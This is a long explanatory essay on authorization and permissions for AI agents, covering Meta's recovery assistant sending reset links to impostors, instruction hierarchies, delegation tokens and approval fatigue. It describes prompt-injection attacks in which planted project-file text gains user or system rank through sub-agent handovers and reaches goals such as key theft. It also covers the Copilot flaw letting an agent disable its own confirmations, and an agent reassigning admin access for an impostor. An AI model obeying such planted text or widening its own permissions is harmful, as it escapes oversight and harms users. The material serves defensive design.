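A more sceptical model might have stopped some of the attacks. But an honest owner and an impostor can send the same message, because an owner who has lost her old address may also give an unfamiliar one. To tell them apart by address, the model would have to see the one on file and notice the difference. Meta's software was supposed to make that check, and a model does it less reliably. The support agents in *KC-Bench* often overlooked this kind of mismatch. The model could instead demand more evidence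 from everyone, but this would make recovery harder for honest users. Isaac and Tan report Meta's claim that its AI agents helped raise the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year, and a warier assistant would lose some of that gain.

The model may also have had no reason to check the address. If Meta's engineers expected other software to reject wrong addresses, the assistant's job was to pass on whatever address it received. This is probably what Meta means when it writes that the tool "functioned as intended".

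Putting people back in the assistant's place would not have guaranteed safety either. In 2025, intruders got into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating an employee and persuading its IT help desk, through a contractor, to reset that employee's credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in operating profit. It proposes verifying such requests through a fixed procedure that does not rely on facts an attacker could look up.

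A working address check would have stopped the requests Meta describes. Software would have compared the two addresses and, because they differed, sent nothing. The impostor could not have changed this by persuading the model, provided that two conditions held.

First, every route to a password reset has to pass through the check. The check seems not to have worked on Meta's "separate code path", which would be a failure of complete mediation. Second, the assistant must not be able to change the address used for the comparison. Press reports and Meta's letter differ on this point. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that hackers said they had asked the bot to change the email address associated with an account. Meta's letter mentions only links sent to addresses "not previously associated" with an account. If the assistant could add an address to the account,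 a later check might have compared the attacker's address with itself and approved the reset. Meta would then have needed to control changes of address as strictly as resets.

The check also has limits that a better model would not fix. It rejects an owner who has lost access to her old email account, and it approves an intruder who has broken into that account. The owner needs another way to prove her identity, and attackers will try to deceive the person or system that handles it. Schneier's warning about other tactics applies to that alternative, but it does not show that the model was the decisive fault in this breach.

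The evidence that a missing check was to blame still comes largely from Meta. No outside examination of the code appears to be public, and Meta sells AI agents to other businesses, so it has a reason to clear its own. But it made the statement in a formal notice to state authorities, in which it admitted a serious mistake. Even if its explanation is right, Meta is still responsible for the design, because it chose to connect the assistant to a recovery route that lacked a working check. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model had received "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

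### The remedy and what followed

Meta told Nebraska that on 31 May it disabled the tool, which took the faulty code out of use, and cancelled every reset link sent through it. It also required a security check for access to all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, so that the check would run before any reset, and it was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. None of the measures in the letter involves changing the model. Meta based these measures on its own diagnosis, so they are not independent evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

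The shutdown may have been narrower than the letter suggests. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision "to leave all products on" and pause one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", while all other ways into the assistant stayed open. The two accounts are consistent if that experiment was the vulnerable tool. In that case, the assistant would have stayed available elsewhere while Meta was still looking for similar faults.

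Before the breach, Meta had warned investors about prompt injection and errors in AI agents in its annual report of January 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes that report in a comparison of AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the United States Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies seldom rewrite such warnings to reflect a particular failure. Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents matched to filings were followed by a revision about the incident itself.

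By December 2026, no lawsuit over the breach and no court ruling or regulator's finding on its cause appears to have become public. In Europe, a finding would most likely come from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises many large technology companies for the European Union. Its main announcements up to mid-November did not mention the breach, but the commission works slowly. The fine it announced on 13 November against the company behind the dating app Tinder ended an inquiry it had opened in January 2020.

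## Ranking instructions by source, and how text gains rank

Model developers defend against false claims of authority by training the model to weigh each piece of text by its source. An instruction from the shop counts for more than one from a customer, and an instruction in a stranger's email normally counts for nothing. The harness makes this possible by labelling the text it gives the model, for instance as a system message, a user message or the output of a tool. *When Context Gets Root*, by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), argues that a harness needs these labels because, without them, a user's request and an attacker's planted text would look alike to the model. (A different team wrote *SEA*.) The paper also finds that harnesses sometimes attach the wrong label, and a model that respects the labels then obeys the wrong person.

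### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed six levels:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that no message can override |
| System | Rules that only OpenAI can set, in the Spec or in a system message |
| Developer | Instructions from the business that builds a product on the model |
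| User | Instructions from whoever uses the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text, files, images and the model's own earlier messages |

The model should discard any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher level, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, it should follow the later one. It should treat anything in the bottom row as information, not instructions. In one example, similar to the refund shop, a business forbids its assistant to give free shipping. The business also passes along a customer's quoted style preferences, which include a demand that the assistant grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should refuse free shipping and close with the thank-you line the customer prefers.

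A higher-ranked source can give authority to text in the bottom row. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README and AGENTS files, which hold instructions for working on the code. OpenAI leaves the model to judge how far this authority extends. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could do serious damage. In another example, a user tells the assistant to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, but an intruder has added steps to the page that turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm those steps.

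OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), controlling the side effects of an action is now a user-level principle instead of a root rule. The 2025 list of side effects included "expanding permissions to systems or data". Users can explicitly override user-level principles, so under the new text they can waive some of that caution. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but relays an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no practical difference because users could already approve such effects.

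The new version also limits what a user's instruction can permit. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. These rules are aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

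### Claims that contradict no instruction

A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but many authority claims do not conflict with any instruction. A customer who types that he is a supervisor is claiming to satisfy the shop's rule on supervisor refunds, and a model that believes him can issue the refund while following every instruction in the right order. The model therefore also needs some guidance on when to believe what people say about themselves.

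OpenAI touches on this in an example about political persuasion. A man describes his age and family and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments that aren't tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The rule prevents this because the model gives the same answer whoever is asking. Under the same rule, the shop's assistant would not issue a supervisor refund on anybody's word, including a real supervisor's.

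OpenAI also warns the model not to let lower-ranked text change how it reads a higher-ranked rule, whether that text is a bare command, a claim that thousands will die, or an argument about what the Spec really means. Even a system message announcing a "safety testing mode" cannot lift a root rule.

The software that builds the model's input chooses the label that gives text its rank. OpenAI defines the user label as covering input from end users and, as a catch-all, other data that a developer wants to give the model, so the label does not establish who someone is. When a business uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user.

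Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks sources more loosely. Its "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but He, Chen and colleagues describe the hierarchy as explicitly non-strict. For example, an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust, and users keep some protections that no operator can remove. The constitution also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinise requests to unlock a behaviour more than requests to be more careful.

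There is a good reason to treat requests for more caution differently from requests for more permission. If somebody falsely claims to be the shop's manager and asks the assistant to avoid swearing, the claim hardly matters, because any customer could have asked for that. If he asks for a larger refund, the answer depends on whether the claim is true. The reasoning is weaker when the restriction affects other people. A false manager who told the assistant to stop all refunds would also be asking for caution, but honest customers would be denied refunds. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash agreed to leave the server, a restriction that would have deprived the owner of his agent.

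Under a related rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a model that cannot tell where an instruction came from should lean towards asking the user before it does anything with serious consequences. This helps when an honest user has unknowingly included a stranger's text in a message, but not when the user is dishonest, because a dishonest user would confirm the instruction.

### Training a model to respect rank

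The standard training method comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. They generated training conversations with instructions at different levels, and trained the model to follow both the higher- and lower-ranked instructions when they were compatible, but to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one when they conflicted. He, Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data has a similar effect, because the model almost always does what the system message asks in past conversations. They do not measure how much this contributes.

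He, Chen and colleagues cite two discouraging early tests, both from 2025. *IHEval* found that models did worse when instructions of different rank conflicted. *Control Illusion* found that separating the roles was often not enough to make models respect them reliably. Both papers predate the models that He, Chen and colleagues tested in 2026, which did considerably better against planted text.

Their experiment used six harnesses for coding agents, each paired with a recent model:

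| Harness | Model |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

In every trial, the agent's task was to set up and start a harmless to-do-list application. Some project files contained hostile text aimed at one of 13 objectives, such as stealing a service's key, deleting a database or giving an outsider control of the machine. The attacker controlled only those files.

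He, Chen and colleagues first tried three published kinds of attack that leave the text at the level of a tool output. One of them formats the text to look like a user's message. Each method had up to ten attempts, and the agents could act without review. The attacks succeeded in 16 of 234 combinations of harness, method and objective. Fourteen of the 16 were on Gemini CLI, and none were on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi.

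That is a strong result, but ranking may not fully explain it. The harmful code was visible, and the models often refused because they recognised what it would do. *Friendly Fire* (2026), which He, Chen and colleagues cite, found that similar attacks can succeed when the code's purpose is hidden. The test also used three existing attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular defence often do better.

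### Origin level and assigned level

The 16 successes are the baseline for the main experiment, in which the harness itself raised the rank of the hostile text. To describe this, He, Chen and colleagues reduce the rankings of several companies to three levels:

tool < user < system

The top level includes anything placed above a user's messages, so a developer's instructions belong there too. A text's origin level, written P(c), is the level at which the text c first enters the agent's input. Whenever the harness builds a fresh input that includes the text, it assigns a level again. If Pₖ(c) is the level after the k-th rebuilding, the text has gained rank when:

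Pₖ(c) > P(c)

The paper calls this instruction privilege escalation. It is a step short of the escalation at the shop, because the text has gained influence over the model but no action has to follow. Whether anything happens depends on what the model then does and what its credential allows.

Text most often gains rank when an agent with a large job passes part of it to a second agent. The second agent starts with a fresh input and needs a request to work on, so the harness puts the first agent's message where a user's request would normally go. If the first agent took the task from a file, text that arrived as a tool output now has the rank of a user's instruction. Under OpenAI's Spec, the first agent's own words have no authority either, so the harness has raised them from the bottom of the ranking. The second agent receives a properly labelled user message, which it is trained to follow.

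Stored text can gain rank in the same way. Some agents can save a goal to keep working towards, or schedule a task for later, and the harness then presents the saved words as a new message from the user. Text can reach the system level if it gets into the saved configuration of a specialised agent, because the harness loads that configuration above anything the user types.

In one test with GPT-5.5, the first agent read a request in a project file to start a server. It examined the server, saw that outsiders could use it to run commands, and refused. A second agent running the same model received the task as a user message and started the server.

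### What promotion did to the results

He, Chen and colleagues tested nine set-ups: the six harnesses with no review of actions, and three of them again with automatic review. Handing work to a second agent achieved all 13 objectives in every set-up. Once the hostile text had reached user level, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

The 97.3% leaves out every attempt in which the text never reached user level. Counting all attempts, success ranged from 31.7% for Claude Code without review to 100% for Codex, and averaged about 65% across the nine set-ups. Most failures came before the handover, so the first agent's caution still lowered the success rate. But even against Claude Code without review, the attacker needed at most five attempts to achieve any objective. The samples are also small. Each objective counted as achieved after one success, and the 97.3% rests on 117 successes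 from roughly 122 promotions.

Promotion to system level succeeded in 80.3% of attempts on average when the attack kept the harmful part in a separate file, outside the instructions. When the instructions stated the harm openly, the attacks achieved 55 of 117 objectives. Claude Code refused every objective it was given, while OpenCode with DeepSeek's model carried out all 13. So not every model followed openly harmful instructions just because they had a high rank.

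The 80.3% also seems to be measured with the hostile configuration already in place. Putting it there was a separate stage, which succeeded in 46.2% of trials on Claude Code with review and in every trial on Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. If the two stages are independent, an attacker had about a 35% chance of completing both in one run against Claude Code with review.

The second agent may comply because the handover changed the label, or because it has less information, since it has not read the suspicious file or examined the code. The experiment does not fully separate these explanations. Doing so would require giving a fresh agent the same bare task at tool level. The best evidence that the label itself matters is that promotion also misled automatic permission reviewers. Some of them identified an action as dangerous but allowed it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

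The effect also occurred through stored goals and scheduled tasks, not only through second agents. He, Chen and colleagues tried four such routes on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and each route achieved all 13 objectives. They did not report a success rate per attempt for these routes.

### Keeping the source with the text

He, Chen and colleagues trace the failure to lost provenance: the harness rebuilds the input without recording where the text came from. They do not build or test a repair, but their definition implies one. The harness would store each text's origin level with it and never assign a higher one:

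Pₖ(c) ≤ P(c)

When a model writes something after reading several texts, the cautious rule is to give its output the lowest level of any of those texts. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a stranger's email about an order and then asks a second agent to refund it. The second agent would see that the request came partly from an email, and could ask the customer whether she wanted a refund. Some designs also use this record of sources to restrict what the agent may do.

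Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for this record. OpenAI's 2025 Spec requires an assistant that delegates work to keep the second agent within the same limits, and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version adds a rule against delegating to get around a restriction. Both rules depend on the first agent detecting a problem. If it doesn't, the second agent cannot correct the mistake, because the harness has already discarded the information needed to do so.

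The cautious rule would make much ordinary work difficult. A coding agent reads files constantly, so almost every task it handed to a second agent would fall to tool level, where the second agent should not treat it as an instruction. The harness could try to label each phrase separately, but a model paraphrases and combines what it has read, so often nobody can tell which words came from the user and which from a file. Somebody would have to approve such a task to restore its rank. People asked to do this many times a day would probably start approving without reading, a danger OpenAI's Spec also mentions.

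The record would also have to persist outside the conversation. Stored goals and schedules would need to keep their labels until the harness loaded them again. Configuration files are harder to handle, because a program the agent runs can write to them without any text passing through the model. The harness would have to track who changed those files, or stop the agent's programs from changing them.

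Some text also starts at too high a level. The origin level records how text arrived, which may not reflect who wrote it. He, Chen and colleagues found that Codex loads a project's AGENTS.md file at user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load a file of the same name at system level. If a stranger wrote that file, its text starts at a level it should not have, and a rule against raising levels would not prevent this. The experiment excluded such cases because every attack had to begin at tool level.

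Even with a perfect record of where each piece of text came from, the model would still determine how much weight that record gets. A customer who falsely claims to be a supervisor would also keep the same rank, because he is the user and did type the message.

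## Who may widen a permission: settings, delegation and human approval

A supervisor at the shop may issue a $300 refund, but only the manager may decide who counts as a supervisor. The manager's permission to change permissions is more dangerous to give to the wrong person than the supervisor's permission to act. If the assistant wrongly issues one refund, the shop loses $300. If it wrongly adds a customer to the list of supervisors, he can order refunds until somebody notices, without having to persuade anyone again. *Agents of Chaos* describes a mistake of the second kind, in which Ash reassigned administrative access on an impostor's orders.

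Suppose the shop keeps its permissions in a file. The harness reads the file before carrying out each tool call and refuses anything the file does not allow. The assistant also keeps notes on customers, so the shop lets it edit any file in its working folder, and the permissions file happens to be in that folder. The following table, which computer scientists call an access matrix, has a row for each principal and a column for each resource:

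| | Customer notes | Standard refunds | Supervisor refunds | Staff pay records | Permissions file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read, edit | Issue | Issue | Read, edit | Read, edit |
| Supervisor | Read, edit | Issue | Issue | None | Read |
| Assistant | Read, edit | Issue | None | None | Read, edit |

Most of the assistant's row looks modest, but the last cell lets it rewrite the whole table, including its own row. A single edit could give it supervisor refunds, the pay records and anything the shop adds later. Taking away its other permissions would not help, because it could give them back to itself.

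### Predicting whether a right can leak

The risk in the shop's table is easy to see because one edit is enough. In a larger system, a program might need a long series of steps, each giving it a permission it needs for the next. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could find every such route.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a fixed list of commands that can change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if they are, carries out a short series of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, one command lets the owner of a file share it with a friend:

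if own ∈ P[owner, file], then add read to P[friend, file]

P[s, o] is the matrix cell that holds the rights of s, a user or program, over the object o. A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands, however long, ends in such a leak. Leaks can be intentional, as when an owner wants a friend to read a file.

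Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind and every starting matrix, whether a given right can ever leak. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape has its own row in the matrix, and the rights in that row record its symbol and whether the machine is currently reading it. The commands simulate the machine's moves and add a row whenever it needs more tape. One right enters the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide in every such system whether the right can leak.

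Despite this result, people can still prove that a particular system is safe, and a person could check the shop's three rows by hand. Harrison and colleagues also found restricted cases that an algorithm can decide. In one, every command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In another, no command creates new rows or columns, but the calculation is probably too slow for large matrices. An AI agent that creates files and starts other agents is closer to the general case because it keeps adding rows and columns.

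A designer can avoid the question by giving the agent no action that adds a right. Let R₀ be the permissions it starts with and Rₙ the permissions it holds after n actions. Each action then leaves its permissions unchanged or removes some of them:

Rₙ₊₁ ⊆ Rₙ

It follows that Rₙ ⊆ R₀ for every n. No sequence of actions, however long, can give the agent a permission it didn't have at the start, so enforcing this limit doesn't require predicting what the agent will try.

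This argument works only if the designer has accounted for every action that adds a right, including indirect ones. Editing the permissions file looks like any other file edit, but it can add a right because the harness reads its permissions from that file. The agent must also be unable to add rights for anyone else, or it could give an accomplice more rights or start a second agent with wider permissions. The argument covers only permissions, not authority. An assistant whose row never changes can still use a permission on behalf of someone who lacks it, as Hardy's compiler did.

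People can still add rights, so the manager can appoint a new supervisor. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest testing the matrix after removing "reliable" subjects, whom the owner trusts not to pass on the right even though they could. The test then shows what everyone else could obtain without their help.

### Settings the agent can write

In 2025, GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programming in editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, had the same flaw as the shop's permissions file. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a report by one of the people who discovered the flaw, Copilot's agent could write files in a project's folder without asking the user. One of those files held the project's settings, including an option that turned off all requests for confirmation. Planted text could therefore mislead the agent into changing that setting, which would let it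 run commands without asking.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The official record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 because an attacker could run code on the developer's computer. The record lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected software, but Embrace The Red demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate Microsoft product.

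GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the editor saved each of the agent's edits to disk before the developer chose whether to keep or undo it. Settings could take effect as soon as the file changed, so a developer who clicked "undo" might already have been attacked.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, fixed it in its August updates. GitHub says that in VS Code the agent can no longer edit files outside the project's folder, and that the editor asks for confirmation before the agent changes sensitive files such as configuration. The confirmation step, which was available only in a preview edition when GitHub described it, is the one that protects a settings file inside the project. With it, the agent needs a person's approval for permissions it could previously grant itself.

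According to VS Code's documentation, requiring confirmation for sensitive edits does not fully protect a file, because commands and other tools may still change it and automatic approval modes can bypass the confirmation. As with Meta's password resets, the check has to cover every way to make the change. Embrace The Red adds that developers often use several AI agents in one project, so one agent could rewrite another's settings. A rule that only stopped each agent from editing its own configuration would not prevent this.

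*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system for scientific computing in which AI agents can freely edit the user's workflow and data folders. The agents need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter their own permissions.

A firmer solution is to store the permissions where the agent's account cannot write, such as on a server that only the manager can change. A misled agent could not alter them even if a careless user approved the edit. The same protection would keep planted text out of configuration files that harnesses load at system level. This arrangement is less convenient, because developers often keep settings in the project's folder so that colleagues receive them with the code, and somebody would have to make by hand the changes that an agent can now make in seconds.

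### Delegation that can only shrink

An agent that hands part of its job to another agent must give it some permissions. The easiest way is to share its own credential. If the shop's assistant does this with an agent that only has to find a parcel, that agent can refund any order until somebody replaces the credential. The assistant could instead pass on a credential that only allows reading the courier's record for one order and expires after ten minutes.

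Software can enforce a rule that no agent passes on more than it has. If C₁ is the set of permissions held by the first agent and Cₖ is the set held by the last agent in a chain of k, then:

Cₖ ⊆ Cₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₁

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that if no single handover adds a permission, no series of handovers does. The rule against adding permissions still allows an agent to pass on everything it has, so the designer must separately require a smaller set and an expiry time.

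*AIP* (2026) describes a token that enforces the rule with digital signatures. The person or system that starts the task signs the first part of the token, which states the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed part that states the recipient, the purpose and a narrower set of permissions. Any part that widens a permission fails verification.

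*AgentCap* (2026) uses a similar chain and treats a request for wider permissions as malformed instead of merely denying it. Its software rechecks every link each time, including whether anybody has revoked it. If the manager revokes the assistant's permission, every agent further down the chain loses any permissions derived from it.

Not all widely used tokens work this way. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard protocol for exchanging tokens can record who is acting for whom, but does not work out a smaller set of permissions at each handover. An auditor could use that record to trace a wrongful refund to the parcel agent, but the record would not have prevented the refund.

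Some tokens let their holder create a narrower version without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives Macaroons and Biscuits as examples. Such tokens suit large networks of agents but cause trouble when a permission can run out. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes two agents that hold the same narrow right when only one use of it is left. Neither agent has more permission than its parent, but together they could use twice what is left. If the shop's assistant may issue only one more refund today, the shop needs a shared count that both agents must check.

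The rule also does not check whether the assistant passed on the right permission. If a customer deceives the assistant, it could delegate permission for the refund he wants, as long as that refund is within its own permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes shrinking delegation as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. It also calls it an open problem to state a task's scope in terms that software can enforce and users can understand. For example, finding out what happened to an order might require one record or twenty.

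A person can also delegate too much by sharing an assistant. Suppose a supervisor builds one under her own account to answer questions about orders, and lets the whole shop use it. It runs with her access whoever is asking, so a trainee who has no permission for supervisor refunds can ask it to issue one. She has in effect lent everyone her full credential, with no expiry date. If the manager later gives her access to the pay records, the assistant gains it too, though nobody decided that it should. The shop can prevent this if the harness identifies the person asking and allows only what both that person and the supervisor may do. The trainee could then get a standard refund from the assistant, but not a supervisor refund.

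### Approval as an outside grant

When an agent asks a person to approve an action, the person grants the permission. Approval therefore counts as an external grant, and the proof about reachable permissions still holds if the agent's reachable permissions include both its initial ones and whatever people grant it. How reassuring this is depends on how carefully those people decide. An approver who says yes to everything is not "reliable" in Harrison and colleagues' sense, and removing her from the matrix would make the system look safer than it is.

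Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of permission requests. The figure alone does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful person would have approved those too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

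Many users save standing rules so that the agent stops asking for permission. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands (text instructions to the computer). It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, another 43% allowed any program in a given programming language, which is practically the same, and 62% had either switched off permission requests or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Unlike an ordinary approval, which covers one action, a standing rule covers every later action that fits it, including some the user never considered.

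Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each coding session, a single permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers knew they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. That doesn't explain the decline over the session, which approval fatigue would predict.

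Anthropic used these results to argue for its own auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But an AI reviewer can also be misled, as some were in the tests where text was promoted to a higher rank. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Standing rules can also fail when people choose them in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, another had a model review them, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.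 The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group. Yan compared the designs as a whole, so the experiment does not show why people with standing rules approved more.

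Judging by Yan's figures, the participants who decided on each action still stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks and people differed, and so did the proportion of bad requests. More than a third of the decisions Yan's participants made involved a bad request, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, so experiments with many bad requests may make approvers look more alert than they usually are.

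Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures could be worse, since people may not notice or admit carelessness. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A system that learned its rules from past approvals could therefore grant permanent permissions based on requests a user approved only because they were tired.

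The approver also depends on the information in the request, which the agent often writes. She may see a plausible reason for the request without seeing the planted text that led the agent to make it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) that attackers could lead coding agents to request standing permissions broader than the task needed.

Honest requests can be uninformative too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026)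 found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

### What the approver sees, and who decides

Despite these weaknesses, approval can handle exceptions that nobody foresaw when writing the permissions. A supervisor can approve a $300 refund for an unusual order without giving the assistant lasting permission to issue such refunds. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* likewise distinguishes making a tool available from approving a particular use of it.

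*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval request should show. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A note from a supplier misleads the agent into copying detailed invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report. The auditor is an approved recipient and the report has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the data came from.

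Their improved request quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states what it would do in combination with earlier steps. It also links that statement to a record of events, so the approver can check it. Separate software keeps the record, so the request does not rely on the agent's account of what it has done. Hossain and colleagues compared this design with three simpler ones. Eighty volunteers, twenty for each design, made twelve decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests:

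| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

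Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, that design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Even with the best design, approvers let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took about twice as long as with a short description and refused slightly more legitimate requests.

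Few people would spend half a minute on every command, so detailed approval requests are practical only if they are rare. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, asking about risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends making mistakes easy to undo, so that users don't have to catch every problem beforehand. Undoing an action could restore a deleted file, but it wouldn't help with invoices the auditor has already read.

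Approval must also apply only to the exact action the person saw. Suppose a supervisor approves a $300 refund on one order, and the assistant then changes the order number. If the harness has recorded only that she approved a refund, the altered call will go through. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if any detail changes after review. The harness can store the complete tool call with the approval, compare it with the call it is about to run, and accept each approval only once. It should also let approvals expire, because a refund that was reasonable in the morning may be a duplicate by the afternoon.

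Approval should come from someone who has the authority to grant the permission. A developer using Claude Code on her own computer can usually decide what it may do there. In the shop, the assistant is talking to a customer, and asking him to confirm a supervisor refund would let an impostor approve his own request. The harness should instead ask a signed-in supervisor, through a channel that neither the customer nor the assistant can write to. If either could, the approval would be no more reliable than a claim of authority in the chat. For larger decisions, the shop could require several approvers, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation. A data owner can also set a limit that no approver can raise.

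A request for a standing permission should go to the manager, even if a supervisor can approve each refund, because granting it changes the permissions file. To decide well, the manager needs a record of what the assistant has done and who approved it. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. With such a record, the manager might see that supervisors had approved the same exception forty times in a month, and check whether they had good reasons before making it a rule.

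## The argument for deciding permissions outside the model

Storing permissions where an agent cannot edit them, and sending exceptions to a signed-in supervisor, both assume that ordinary software should decide who may do what. The argument for that assumption has five steps:

1. The model decides from the text it receives.
2. An impostor can supply the same text as an authorised person.
3. So no rule that reads only that text can both admit the authorised person and refuse the impostor.
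4. The system around the model can know who is asking.
5. So the decision must use that knowledge, in a place where the conversation cannot change it.

Step 3 has a short proof. The steps about what models receive, what impostors can type and what information is available to systems are factual claims, and each has exceptions. Step 5 does not follow from the other four steps alone.

### Why the text alone cannot settle the matter

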